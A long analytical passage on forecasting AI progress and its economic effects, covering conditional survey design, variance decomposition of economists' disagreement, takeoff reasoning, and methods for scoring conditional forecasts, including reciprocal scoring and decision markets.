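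The same year can therefore mean different things in two surveys. The institute's superforecasters gave a conditional median of 2047. The AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey also gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047, but they were asked to assume only that scientific work continues without major disruption, not that such AI would ever arrive. If the superforecasters gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, their unconditional chance of AGI by 2047 would be 40%, 10 percentage points below the researchers'. The surveys also define the milestone differently, so the matching dates are mostly a coincidence.

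Organisers can avoid the confusion by asking for the probability of AGI by several fixed years, with "never" as a possible answer. If they prefer to ask for dates, they should publish the unconditional median next to the conditional one.

### Testing the coherence of language models

Checks like these are especially useful for language models, because a model can answer thousands of related questions without seeing its earlier answers. A person filling in a survey can look back and make her numbers fit. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a benchmark built on this idea. It contains groups of logically related questions, including the following, where P and Q are events:

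| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of P and "not P" sum to 100% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of the same question get the same answer |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, then P is no more likely than Q |
| And/or | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" |
| Conditional | P times "Q if P" equals "P and Q" |
| Expected evidence | P satisfies the law of total probability when split by Q |

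A model that answers 50% to every question fails the conditional check but passes most of the others (negation, paraphrase, consequence, and/or, and expected evidence). It fails because its probabilities for A and for B given A multiply to 25%, but it gives 50% for A and B both happening.

The benchmark measures the size of an inconsistency by how much a trader could earn from it without taking any risk. Suppose a model gives a milestone a 50% chance, gives high growth a 60% chance if AI reaches the milestone, and gives the two together a 20% chance. The last answer should be 30%. A trader who could bet at these prices would make three trades:

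- sell a contract for 60 cents that pays $1 if growth is high, with a refund if AI misses the milestone
- sell, for 30 cents, a contract that pays 60 cents if AI reaches the milestone
- buy a contract for 20 cents that pays $1 if both happen

The trader makes 10 cents in all three cases. If AI misses the milestone, she refunds the first contract, keeps the 30 cents from the second and loses 20 cents on the third. If AI reaches it and growth is high, she loses 40 cents on the first contract and 30 on the second, and gains 80 on the third. If AI reaches it and growth is low, she gains 60 cents on the first contract, and loses 30 on the second and 20 on the third.

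The study also found that models with more consistent answers tended to forecast more accurately. This is useful for questions about 2050, where forecasts can't be scored for decades, but the correlation comes from questions that resolved much sooner and may not hold for events unlike anything in a model's training data. The benchmark dates from December 2024, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

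An organiser could give the economists' whole survey to a current model in the same way, asking each question in a separate conversation. The organiser could then repeat the survey with the scenarios reworded to see how much the model's conditional forecasts depend on phrasing. This is hard to learn from people who can spare eight hours only once.

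## Separating disagreement about timelines from disagreement about takeoff and effects

Two coherent forecasters can disagree about growth because they disagree about how soon AI will become very capable, or about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham thinks disagreement about timing explains most of the dispute over AI and growth, while Karger and colleagues think disagreement about the effects explains most of it.

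In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, Cunningham wrote that the disagreement between economists who expect little growth and AI insiders who expect a great deal is "about the AI, not about the economics". By economics he meant AI's current impact, how fast it spreads, and how easily its services can replace human ones. On this view, the two groups would mostly agree if they pictured the same AI.

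The forecasts Cunningham collected give this view some support, because most of the low ones assume AI not much better than today's. Economists at the International Monetary Fund used almost the same inputs as Acemoglu, including that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, and found gains for Europe of 0.2 percentage points a year. Goldman Sachs counted only work activities up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, left out physical labour, and found 1.5 points. Korinek and Suh let the range of tasks AI can do expand until it covers everything, and found growth of 18%.

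But these forecasts don't show what Acemoglu would predict if he accepted Korinek and Suh's assumption about AI. Researchers can ask that kind of question directly in a survey. Karger and colleagues conclude from theirs that economists disagree mainly about what AI of a given capability would do, and much less about how capable it will be.

AI Frontiers takes a position between the two. It traces the spread in published forecasts to three questions: which tasks AI can automate, whether institutions will let firms use it, and whether it can automate innovation. The first is about AI and the second is about economics. The third involves AI and economics, because explosive growth requires both AI that can do research and discoveries that don't get harder to find too quickly.

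### How the survey splits the variance

Suppose someone picks an economist at random and then draws one possible growth rate from her forecast. Repeating this many times gives a wide spread of growth rates, for four reasons:

- each economist is unsure what growth would be in a given scenario
- economists disagree about what growth would be in a given scenario
- each economist is unsure which scenario will happen
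- economists disagree about how likely each scenario is

Karger and colleagues measure how much each of these contributes to the total variance. They use the law of total variance, which also underlies the variance check on individual forecasts, but apply it to the whole group, first to scenarios and then to the forecasters within each part.

Let pᵢ be the probability that forecaster i gives to rapid progress. She expects growth of mᵢ₁ with rapid progress and mᵢ₀ without it, with standard deviations of sᵢ₁ and sᵢ₀. M₁ and M₀ are the averages of these expectations across forecasters, with each forecaster weighted by the probability she gives to that case. D is the difference, M₁ − M₀. The four parts are then

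Uncertainty within scenarios = average of pᵢsᵢ₁² + (1 − pᵢ)sᵢ₀²

Disagreement within scenarios = average of pᵢ(mᵢ₁ − M₁)² + (1 − pᵢ)(mᵢ₀ − M₀)²

Uncertainty between scenarios = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) × D²

Disagreement between scenarios = variance of pᵢ × D²

The last two lines come from treating the scenario as a coin flip between M₁ and M₀. For forecaster i, the result has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)D² and mean M₀ + pᵢD. The means differ between forecasters only because pᵢ does, so the variance of the means is D² times the variance of pᵢ.

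Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented forecasters:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |

A and B both have a standard deviation of 0.9 points for growth with rapid progress and 0.6 points without it. M₁ is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 6% = 7.6%, because A supplies four-fifths of the probability given to rapid progress. M₀ is 2.24%, so D is 5.36 points. The two probabilities are each 15 percentage points from their average, so disagreement between scenarios is 0.15² × 5.36² ≈ 0.65, or 11% of the total variance. Disagreement within scenarios is 0.19, or 3%. The method would therefore support Cunningham if the survey's respondents were like A and B.

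### What the economists' answers show

The real economists' answers look very different. The table shows each part's share of the total variance in per cent.

| | Uncertainty within scenarios | Disagreement within scenarios | Uncertainty between scenarios | Disagreement between scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 78.7 | 16.1 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 75.3 | 19.4 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
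| Participation, 2030 | 85.2 | 11.6 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Participation, 2050 | 56.7 | 39.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 73.7 | 25.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Wealth share, 2050 | 79.0 | 19.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

For growth in 2030, each economist's own uncertainty accounts for 83.6% of the variance (the first and third columns combined). Even an economist who knew which scenario would happen would usually be very unsure about growth. Disagreement among economists accounts for the other 16% or so, and nearly all of it is about growth in a given scenario.

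Taking square roots converts these shares of variance into standard deviations, measured in percentage points. The total standard deviation for 2030 growth is 1.49 points. Uncertainty within scenarios accounts for a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, disagreement within scenarios for 0.6, and disagreement about the chance of rapid progress for less than 0.1.

Economists disagree most about labour force participation in 2050. Disagreement within scenarios accounts for 39.7% of the variance, or a standard deviation of about 4 points. Among AI experts it accounts for 61.7%, more than their own uncertainty does.

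Karger and colleagues describe the economists' disagreement as mostly about the effects of "highly capable" AI, but their appendix suggests that this is too narrow. The combined slow and moderate case accounts for 32.2 percentage points of the 39.7% for participation, and rapid progress for 7.4. For growth in 2030, the figures are 10.5 and 5.6. Much of the disagreement would therefore remain if AI never made rapid progress, and it is probably partly about ageing, immigration and ordinary growth. Rapid progress contributes less partly because economists think it unlikely. If it happened, they would disagree about growth in 2030 almost twice as much as if it didn't, with standard deviations of roughly 0.9 and 0.5 points.

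Karger and colleagues lacked separate ranges for slow and moderate progress, so they had to combine the two, which also hides some disagreement about AI. Economists disagree most about the chance of slow progress. A quarter of them put it at 16.8% or less and another quarter at 60% or more. For rapid progress, the corresponding figures are much closer, at 6.7% and 20%. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, their growth forecasts for the combined case will differ, and the calculation counts that difference as disagreement about economics.

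A rough estimate suggests that this doesn't change the overall result. The median economist expected growth in 2030 to be 0.6 points higher with moderate progress than with slow progress. If economists' views on how to divide the combined case have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, that contributes a standard deviation of 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 points to their growth forecasts, or just under 1% of the total variance. Counting this variance as disagreement about AI would roughly quadruple the share assigned to such disagreement, but the share would still be far below 15%.

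The calculation also leaves out the answers that Karger and colleagues removed as incoherent, and some disagreement within scenarios may come from respondents imagining different robots or software for the same scenario. But a simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-average chance had only slightly higher unconditional growth forecasts than the rest, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily.

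### Small effects make disagreement about AI look small

Disagreement between scenarios depends heavily on how much respondents think rapid progress would change growth, because the formula contains the square of that change, D². Suppose one person gives rapid progress a 10% chance and another gives it 50%. If both think it would raise growth from 2% to 3%, their unconditional forecasts are 2.1% and 2.5%, a difference of 0.4 percentage points. If both think it would raise growth to 15%, the same disagreement about the probability of rapid progress leads to forecasts of 3.3% and 8.5%, a difference of 5.2 points.

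The same thing happens with forecasters A and B. If both lower their forecasts of growth under rapid progress by three points, to 5% and 3%, they still disagree by 30 percentage points about the chance of rapid progress and by two points about growth in that case. But D falls from 5.36 to 2.36. Disagreement about AI falls from 11% of the variance to 7%, while disagreement about economics rises from 3% to 11%. This reverses the answer to Cunningham's question.

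The economists' published results imply that D is about one point for growth in 2030. If the spread of probabilities and the disagreements within scenarios stayed the same, D would have to be about seven points for the two kinds of disagreement to be equal. People who expected such large effects would probably also disagree more about their size, so the true threshold is likely higher. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% when calculating variances so that a few extreme forecasts would not dominate. The cap is reasonable for describing a typical economist, but it limits how large D can be.

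Most economists in the survey expect even rapid AI progress to raise growth by only about one percentage point, so their disagreements about AI hardly affect their growth forecasts. This doesn't show that Cunningham is wrong, because someone who expects explosive growth from very capable AI could accept the calculation and still think AI timelines are the most important thing to argue about.

### Splitting the gap between two people

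For a dispute between two forecasters, there is a simpler calculation than the variance formula. Suppose both expect the same growth without rapid progress. Let p be the probability each gives to rapid progress and e the extra growth each expects from it. The gap between their forecasts is

p₂e₂ − p₁e₁ = (p₂ − p₁) × average e + (e₂ − e₁) × average p

The first term is the part due to probabilities, and the second is the part due to effects. For example, suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects it to raise growth from 2% to 3%, while an insider gives it a 50% chance and expects it to raise growth from 2% to 15%. Their growth forecasts are 2.1% and 8.5%, a gap of 6.4 percentage points.

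Due to probabilities: 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 points

Due to effects: 12 × 0.3 = 3.6 points

This fairly even split doesn't show how the two parts depend on each other. The economist's forecast would rise by 0.4 points if she adopted only the insider's probability, and by 1.2 points if she adopted only the insider's view of the effects. Adopting both would close the whole gap of 6.4 points, so three-quarters of the gap exists only because she and the insider disagree about both.

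Both sides of the debate can sound right partly because the apparent source of the disagreement depends on which of the insider's views the economist accepts first. If she starts with the effects, the remaining disagreement over probability accounts for 5.2 points and the dispute appears to be about AI, whereas starting with the probability leaves 6 points of disagreement over effects and makes it appear to be about economics. A study that reports only one order will give a misleading answer about the source of the disagreement.

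### Economists against insiders

Cunningham's claim is about why economists and AI insiders disagree, while the variance figures above describe disagreement among economists. Economists could agree with one another about AI and still disagree with insiders.

The survey also included AI experts, and pooling them with the economists barely changes the result. For growth in 2050, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 26.3% of the pooled variance, and disagreement about the chance of rapid progress accounts for 0.3%. Comparing the two groups' forecasts directly gives a similar result. Weighting each group's median growth forecasts for 2050 by the average probabilities it gave the scenarios yields about 2.6% for economists and 3.7% for AI experts. Using the AI experts' probabilities instead would raise the economists' figure by only about 0.02 percentage points. The AI experts expect more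 growth in every scenario, including the slow one.

This comparison isn't a good test of Cunningham's claim, because the AI experts in the survey gave rapid progress an average probability of 16.1%, only slightly above the economists' 14.0%. Nearly half of the AI experts were policy researchers rather than AI company staff. Karger and colleagues accept that the survey may have missed people with the most extreme views about AI progress. *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by a superforecaster who took part, notes that the organisers listed 2,209 industry professionals before removing duplicates and that only 30 finished the survey. Its author suspects that the company staff who expected the least from AI were the most willing to take time off work for the survey.

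His own forecasts show how the survey might have looked with more such people. In a later survey with equivalent questions, he gave rapid progress a 49% chance, moderate progress 48% and slow progress 3%. His median forecast for growth between 2030 and 2050 was 32% a year. If an economist with the median forecast for each scenario adopted his probabilities, her forecast for 2050 would rise from 2.6% to 3.1%, still about 29 percentage points below his.

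The remaining gap may partly reflect disagreement about AI rather than economics, because respondents also had to judge how AI would develop after 2030. The superforecaster expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s, whether progress up to 2030 was moderate or rapid. He suspects that many others assumed AI would more or less stop improving in 2030. The variance calculation counts disagreement about AI in 2040 as disagreement within scenarios, so it looks like disagreement about economics. We therefore can't tell from the 2050 results whether Cunningham is right about the long run.

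The 2030 results are a better test because such differences have little time to develop by then. Here the superforecaster mostly agrees with Karger and colleagues. He thinks he disagrees with the median participant about 2030 mainly because he expects firms to adopt AI faster.

He doubts that capability and adoption are separate questions over longer periods. If AI can set up and run companies, those companies can replace slower competitors without waiting for managers to retrain their staff. How fast AI spreads then depends partly on what it can do. That's a good reason to treat the usual history of adoption with caution, although AI-run companies would still need customers, permits and premises.

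Some evidence also suggests that people who take full automation seriously disagree about its effects. Karger and colleagues cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. Moll and Imas also assume very capable AI, but expect growth of only 4–5%.

### Accepting a milestone without imagining it

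Respondents might also give a forecast for a scenario without fully picturing it. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) says he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. He now thinks this might happen, and that the consequences would be extreme.

One economist's change of mind is weak evidence about the others, and eight hours is a long time to spend on a survey. But if more of them came to expect extreme effects after thinking about full automation for longer, D would increase, and their disagreements about AI would start to affect their growth forecasts. An organiser could test this by asking half of the respondents to describe daily life and business in the rapid scenario in detail before forecasting.

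### Why a milestone's date still matters

Conditional questions are meant to remove disagreement about timelines by having all forecasters assume the same milestone. Forecasters with different timelines may still disagree, because they tend to start from different beliefs about how hard AI research is, and the milestone's date is also evidence of that difficulty.

Suppose AI research is either easy or hard, and the milestone will certainly arrive at some point. If research is easy, there is a 40% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2027, a 5% chance that it arrives after 2040, and a 70% chance of a fast takeoff whenever it arrives. If research is hard, the corresponding chances are 2%, 60% and 10%. Two people accept all these numbers, but one thinks there is a 50% chance that research is easy, and the other thinks there is a 10% chance.

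| Probability of a fast takeoff | Person who gives "easy" 50% | Person who gives "easy" 10% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No date given | 40% | 16% | 24 points |
| Milestone by the end of 2027 | 67% | 51% | 16 points |
| Milestone after 2040 | 15% | 11% | 4 points |

An early milestone suggests that research is easy, so it raises both forecasts, and the sceptic's by more. A gap of 16 points still remains. An organiser who believed that conditioning on the milestone had removed disagreement about timelines would attribute this gap to different theories of takeoff, even though the two people have the same theory. The partial convergence on acceleration in METR's pilot could partly have arisen in this way.

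With the later date, the gap nearly disappears because both people conclude that research was hard. It would therefore help to ask the same forecasters about takeoff after an early and a late milestone date. If they disagree by similar amounts in both cases, the disagreement probably has little to do with timelines.

### Whether early arrival means a fast takeoff

An early milestone also does not necessarily imply a fast takeoff. Suppose a forecaster expects AI capabilities, on some suitable scale, to double every eight months. She thinks the milestone is six doublings away and superintelligence another six, so she expects the milestone in four years and superintelligence four years later. But the milestone arrives after two years.

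Suppose an AI milestone arrives earlier than a forecaster expected. One explanation is that capabilities doubled every four months, faster than she had assumed. If they continue to do so, superintelligence will follow in two years instead of four. Another is that capabilities doubled at the rate she expected, but the milestone needed only three doublings, fewer than she had assumed. Superintelligence could then still be six doublings and four years away, or further if the milestone was less impressive than she had thought. Whether the early arrival should shorten her takeoff forecast depends on which explanation she finds more likely.

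Another argument that early arrival could mean a slower takeoff is based on hardware. The computing power available to AI companies has been growing quickly, so a company that reached a milestone later would have more chips and could run more AI researchers from the first day.

The size of this effect depends on why the milestone was late. Suppose computing power grows 100-fold during the delay. If the delay came from a missing idea, and the AI needs no more computing power than it would have needed earlier, the company can run 100 times as many copies. But suppose the AI needed 100 times as much computing power to train. As a rule of thumb, the computing power needed to run a model rises with the square root of the computing power used to train it, when developers increase the model's size and its training data in proportion. Each copy would then need ten times as much computing power, so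 the company could run only ten times as many copies. Experiments on the scale of its best model would need 100 times as much, so it could run no more of those than before. If such experiments are the main bottleneck, the extra hardware would hardly speed up takeoff.

The growth rate of computing power matters as well as the amount. If investment in data centres slows after a few years, an early takeoff would happen while hardware was still improving quickly, and a late one would depend more on software. This would make takeoff faster after an early milestone, the opposite of what the argument about the stock of chips implies.

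Current models treat the date in different ways:

- In Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast, which keeps training computation fixed, the formula for the length of each step doesn't contain a date. The date affects the result only through their judgement that an early coder would make an early AI researcher more likely.
- Their newer model takes trends in computing power and staff as inputs, so a takeoff that begins in a different year has different resources. It now also allows for the time needed to train new models before better algorithms can be used, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Its authors' dates assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown.
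- Models of a software explosion, such as Forethought's, depend on how much room software has left to improve. If a milestone is late because developers needed much better algorithms, less of that room may remain. If it is late because they needed more hardware, as much may remain as before.
- In Epoch AI's GATE, as Cunningham summarises it, investment in computing power drives automation, and automation drives growth. Anyone who changes the assumptions about computing power therefore changes both the timeline and the economic effects.

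None of these models establishes a general rule that early arrival leads to a fast or a slow takeoff. A forecaster who expects takeoff speed to depend on arrival time should be able to say whether she is relying on the pace of research, the growth of hardware or something else, because these have different implications for takeoff if the milestone arrives late.

### Less time to adapt

Early arrival also changes the effects on society, even if takeoff is equally fast. Suppose AI will eventually halve the number of jobs in an occupation, and 3% of its workers retire or leave each year. If employers can spread the reduction over 20 years and don't replace people who leave, they need to dismiss only about 4% of the original workforce. If they do it in two years, they must dismiss about 44%.

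If AI reaches a milestone early, it will probably add less to growth in the first few years afterwards, because firms will have had less time to reorganise, there will be fewer robots and data centres, and regulators may not have decided what to allow. An early date probably also increases the risk of catastrophe, because governments and safety researchers will have had less time to develop protections.

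### Which link each study isolates

Forecasters disagree about several points in the chain from a milestone to faster AI progress to changes in society, and no study so far has isolated all of these disagreements.

| Study | What it holds fixed | What the forecasts then cover |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham's comparison | Nothing in common, since each forecast makes its own assumptions | The whole chain at once |
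| Karger and colleagues | AI capabilities at the end of 2030 | Adoption and economic effects by 2030; later AI progress as well by 2050 |
| METR's pilot | An AI milestone by 2027, then a threefold acceleration | The step to acceleration, and separately the step to extreme social effects |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast | A superhuman coder in March 2027 | Further AI progress only |
| Korinek and colleagues' model | AI capabilities and how widely firms use them | Growth, wages and unemployment |

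The survey of economists comes closest to isolating how AI capabilities affect the economy, especially for 2030. METR asked separately about acceleration and its consequences, and its forecasters moved closer together only on acceleration. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk also disagreed mainly about what would follow powerful AI, rather than whether it would arrive this century.

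To test Cunningham's claim directly, an organiser would need economists and AI insiders who disagree about timelines. Both groups would forecast growth for the ten years after AI becomes able to do all human work at a stated cost, first assuming this happens in 2030, then assuming 2045. The scenario would also need to specify how much AI improves during those ten years. If the two groups' forecasts were close for both dates, Cunningham would be right about why they disagree. If the insiders still expected several times as much growth as the economists, the dispute would be about economics.

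## Scoring forecasts whose condition may never be met

A conditional forecast can be checked directly against outcomes only if its condition is met. If economists and AI insiders forecast growth in a fully automated economy, their answers would show where they disagree, but nobody could tell who was right unless such an economy arrived.

Economists gave the rapid scenario an average chance of 14%, which implies an 86% chance that their forecasts for it can never be tested. If rapid progress does happen, their forecasts for slow and moderate progress will be untestable instead. Karger and colleagues also only asked respondents to imagine the panel that decides which scenario occurred, so someone would have to convene a real panel, or agree on a substitute, before scoring any of the forecasts.

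### What an unlikely condition does to a score

A common way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports r, her expected score is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

She can only control the last term, which is zero when she reports what she believes. If the organisers score her only when a condition C occurs, the expected score becomes

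P(C) × [q(1 − q) + (r − q)²]

An honest answer still gives the forecaster the best expected score, however unlikely C is, as long as she thinks it has some chance of happening. But the expected penalty for a bad answer is now P(C) × (r − q)², which shrinks as P(C) falls.

Suppose an hour's thought would lead an economist to forecast a 30% chance that growth exceeds 4% if AI progress is rapid, but she writes 50% to save time. If progress does turn out to be rapid, the organisers deduct $100 times her Brier score from a bonus. The careless answer costs her an expected $4 if rapid progress is certain, but only 56 cents if it has a 14% chance. The survey paid experts $100 an hour, so they would earn 56 cents in about 20 seconds.

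A forecaster's incentive to answer carefully depends on how likely she thinks the condition is. Someone who gives rapid progress a 1% chance expects to lose only 4 cents by answering carelessly. The incentive is weakest for people who doubt that AI will get very far, although organisers need their careful answers to find out what the two sides disagree about. Raising the stakes to $714 would restore the expected penalty of $4 for someone who gives the condition a 14% chance, but someone who gives it a 1% chance would still expect to lose only 29 cents.

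Even well-motivated forecasts would provide little evidence of skill. According to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 different questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones. If each question had its own unrelated condition with a 14% chance of being met, organisers would need to ask about 700 to score about 100. The survey's forecasts for rapid progress all share one condition, so either all of them become testable or none do. The typical economist's range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress was also wide, from 1% to 7%, so most plausible results would fall inside it.

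### Conditional pairs on Metaculus

In a conditional pair, Metaculus calls the condition the parent question and the outcome the child question. When the parent resolves, Metaculus annuls the branch that didn't happen, giving it no score, and treats the other branch as an ordinary question.

In one early pair, the parent question was whether Bing would have 5% of the search market by March 2024, and the child question was whether Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. The community gave the fall a 56% chance if Bing succeeded and 44% if it didn't. Metaculus explains the scoring with the case where Bing fails and Alphabet falls anyway. Under a Brier score, the 44% forecast would then score 0.56² ≈ 0.31, and the 56% forecast would not be scored. A user with limited time should therefore work on the branch she thinks more likely, though for an AI milestone that may be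 the less interesting one.

Metaculus separates annulled questions from ambiguous ones, where the facts are unclear. AI milestones are prone to ambiguity. If people cannot agree whether AI has matched human researchers, neither the forecast that assumes it has nor the forecast that assumes it hasn't can be scored.

A pair of conditional forecasts can also fail to show the condition's effect if the outcome happens first. Alphabet's value could have fallen in 2023, before anyone knew Bing's market share for March 2024. Both forecasts should then have risen to 100%, without showing how Bing's success affects Alphabet. Metaculus also suggested a pair on whether a US company would buy TikTok's American business before 2024 if the US didn't ban TikTok before then. A sale in June might have removed the reason for a ban, and the outcome would then have helped bring about the condition.

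METR's pilot had a similar problem, since its two-year period of faster progress could begin before AI reached the milestone. Organisers can avoid this by counting only outcomes in a fixed period after the condition is met, and by closing the question to new forecasts once the condition is met or the outcome occurs. They then have to wait longer for the result.

Questions with short horizons can be scored sooner. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) planned about 60 conditional questions over 14 months, with one new question each week, and its page lists 50. Each pair yields one scored branch, so 50 pairs give at most half the scored branches needed to identify skill reliably. Short-horizon questions also can't cover the effects of very capable AI on an economy over twenty years. By contrast, the Metaculus series based on the conditional trees of McCaslin and colleagues runs until 2100.

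### Markets that refund trades

Refunds in a conditional prediction market make contracts with unlikely conditions poor investments. Suppose a contract on high growth costs 50 cents and is refunded unless AI progress is rapid. If progress is rapid, the contract pays $1 if growth is high and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks high growth has a 60% chance if progress is rapid expects to make 10 cents if that condition is met. With a 14% chance of rapid progress, her expected profit is 1.4 cents on 50 cents. If the market takes four years to settle, that is about 0.7% a year, which is worse than many savings accounts. Unless the market pays interest on her stake, she has little reason to correct the price even if she's sure it's wrong.

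When someone uses the prices to make a decision, refunds can even reward dishonesty. Suppose a government will adopt whichever of two policies has the higher market price, where the price represents the policy's chance of success. The market correctly prices policy X at 80% and prices policy Y at 20%, but a trader knows that Y's true chance is 60%. If she buys Y until its price reaches 60%, the government still chooses X and her trades on Y are refunded. But if she also sells X until its price falls to 50%, the government chooses Y. Her trades on X are then refunded and she expects a large profit on Y, while the government ends up with the worse policy.

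*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that a fully informed trader can profit in this way in some decision markets. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that always choosing the option with the best forecast can break the incentive to be truthful. The standard solution is to give every option some chance of being chosen and to pay more for forecasts about options that were unlikely to be chosen. The decision-maker must then sometimes choose an option with a worse forecast, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out. Nobody chooses whether AI reaches a milestone, so this problem mainly affects markets used to decide what to do about AI.

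### Paying for time and explanations

The survey of economists paid participants by the hour and awarded prizes for the best explanations, so rewards did not depend on waiting for outcomes. Hourly pay gives people a reason to spend time on an unlikely scenario, but no particular reason to get the number right. The prizes reward reasoning that the judges can follow, but a familiar argument, such as one from the history of electricity, is easier to defend than an unusual one that might be correct.

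An experiment with short-term questions suggests that paying people for accuracy improves their forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after exclusions. In early June 2021, participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Everyone received $5. One randomly assigned group competed for $100 prizes based on accuracy, while a control group was told that its prizes would be awarded by lottery. The accuracy group forecast more accurately (p < 0.001), and its median participant spent 41 minutes on the survey, compared with 37 in the control group. The participants were online workers answering short questions, so the result may not apply to economists who have reputations at stake and are paid for eight hours of work.

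### Scoring forecasters against one another

The same experiment tested reciprocal scoring, which doesn't require a known outcome. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate teams and pay each forecaster according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. They can score the forecasts as soon as everyone has submitted them, including forecasts about a scenario that never happens.

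The hope is that the best way to predict careful people's answers is to work out the truth, but this isn't guaranteed. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, and none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. They could also all say 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna will do the serious modelling whatever happens, and they expect anyone who does it to reach the same answer, their best choice is to do it too.

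Karger, Monrad and colleagues discuss four ways the method can fail:

- A forecaster expects the other team to be biased, and copies the bias.
- She knows something the others don't, and ignores it because it won't affect their answers.
- Everyone makes a lazy guess.
- Friends on different teams agree on their answers in advance.

Their main remedies are to recruit people with strong records, keep team membership anonymous and use large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰).

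In the experiment, a third randomly assigned group competed to predict the answers of a panel of superforecasters. The main measure was the error in each person's median forecast. On it, this group was about as accurate as the group paid for true accuracy (p = 0.40) and more accurate than the control group (p = 0.001). It did slightly worse on a second measure (p = 0.03), but that measure is hard to interpret because it added up the squared distances between the true value and each person's five percentiles, which penalises anyone who honestly gives a wide range.

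The questions resolved within four weeks, and participants could look up recent values for most of them. Forecasters have much less to look up about the economy of 2050, and reciprocal scoring can then move their forecasts towards the information they all share. Suppose every forecaster knows that the historical growth rate is 2% and also has private evidence that deserves equal weight. If one forecaster's private evidence points to 6%, her best estimate is 4%. She should then expect the others' private evidence to point to 4% on average, and their estimates to average 3%. Reciprocal scoring therefore rewards her for saying 3%. If she expects the others to make the same adjustment, she should go lower still, and if everyone cares only about the prize, the only stable answer in this example is 2%.

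The paper's mathematical model avoids this result by assuming that all answers seem equally likely before people gather evidence, and that forecasters care somewhat about the truth. The first assumption is doubtful for economic growth, where everyone has seen the historical figures. Letting teams share their evidence helps because it makes private evidence common knowledge.

The choice of team matters even more when experts disagree. In the conditional trees study, the experts' average probability of human extinction from AI was more than 60 times the superforecasters'. A forecaster paid to match one of these groups would give a number close to its average, and her score would measure how well she understood that group.

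Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market based on a similar idea. People report one after another, and after each report the market may close at random. When it closes, it pays nearly everyone according to how close their report was to the final one, whose author has seen all the earlier reports and so has the most information. *Carroll Mechanisms* concludes that such markets give participants an incentive to report honestly only if they share a common prior, meaning they would agree given the same evidence. This assumption looks weak for AI risk, where an alternative to waiting for the outcome would be most useful, because months of shared evidence and argument did little to reduce the disagreement between the two sides of that debate.

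In their paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues describe a safer use, which they call shadowing. Organisers ask each long-run question twice, once about the outcome and once about another team's forecast of it. The second answer provides quick feedback, while the first stays on record in case someone can eventually check it. Karger and colleagues recommend treating the quick scores with caution because they are imperfect substitutes for accuracy.

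### A milestone that arrived years early

A few conditions have already been met. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, first unconditionally and then under 13 scenarios for what AI could do.

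The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of their practical knowledge by early 2026. The superforecasters' results were similar. If AI instead gave many non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill, the experts' median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

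Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested existing models and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists by April 2025. AI had probably met a second milestone in the study too.

This is a clear failure of the timing forecast. It also affects the unconditional forecast. An expert who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if the milestone is reached can coherently give the milestone at most a 0.3% / 1.5% = 20% chance of arriving by early 2026. Once she learns that AI has reached it, her answers imply that she should raise her risk estimate for 2028 from 0.3% to 1.5%, unless other evidence has changed her mind.

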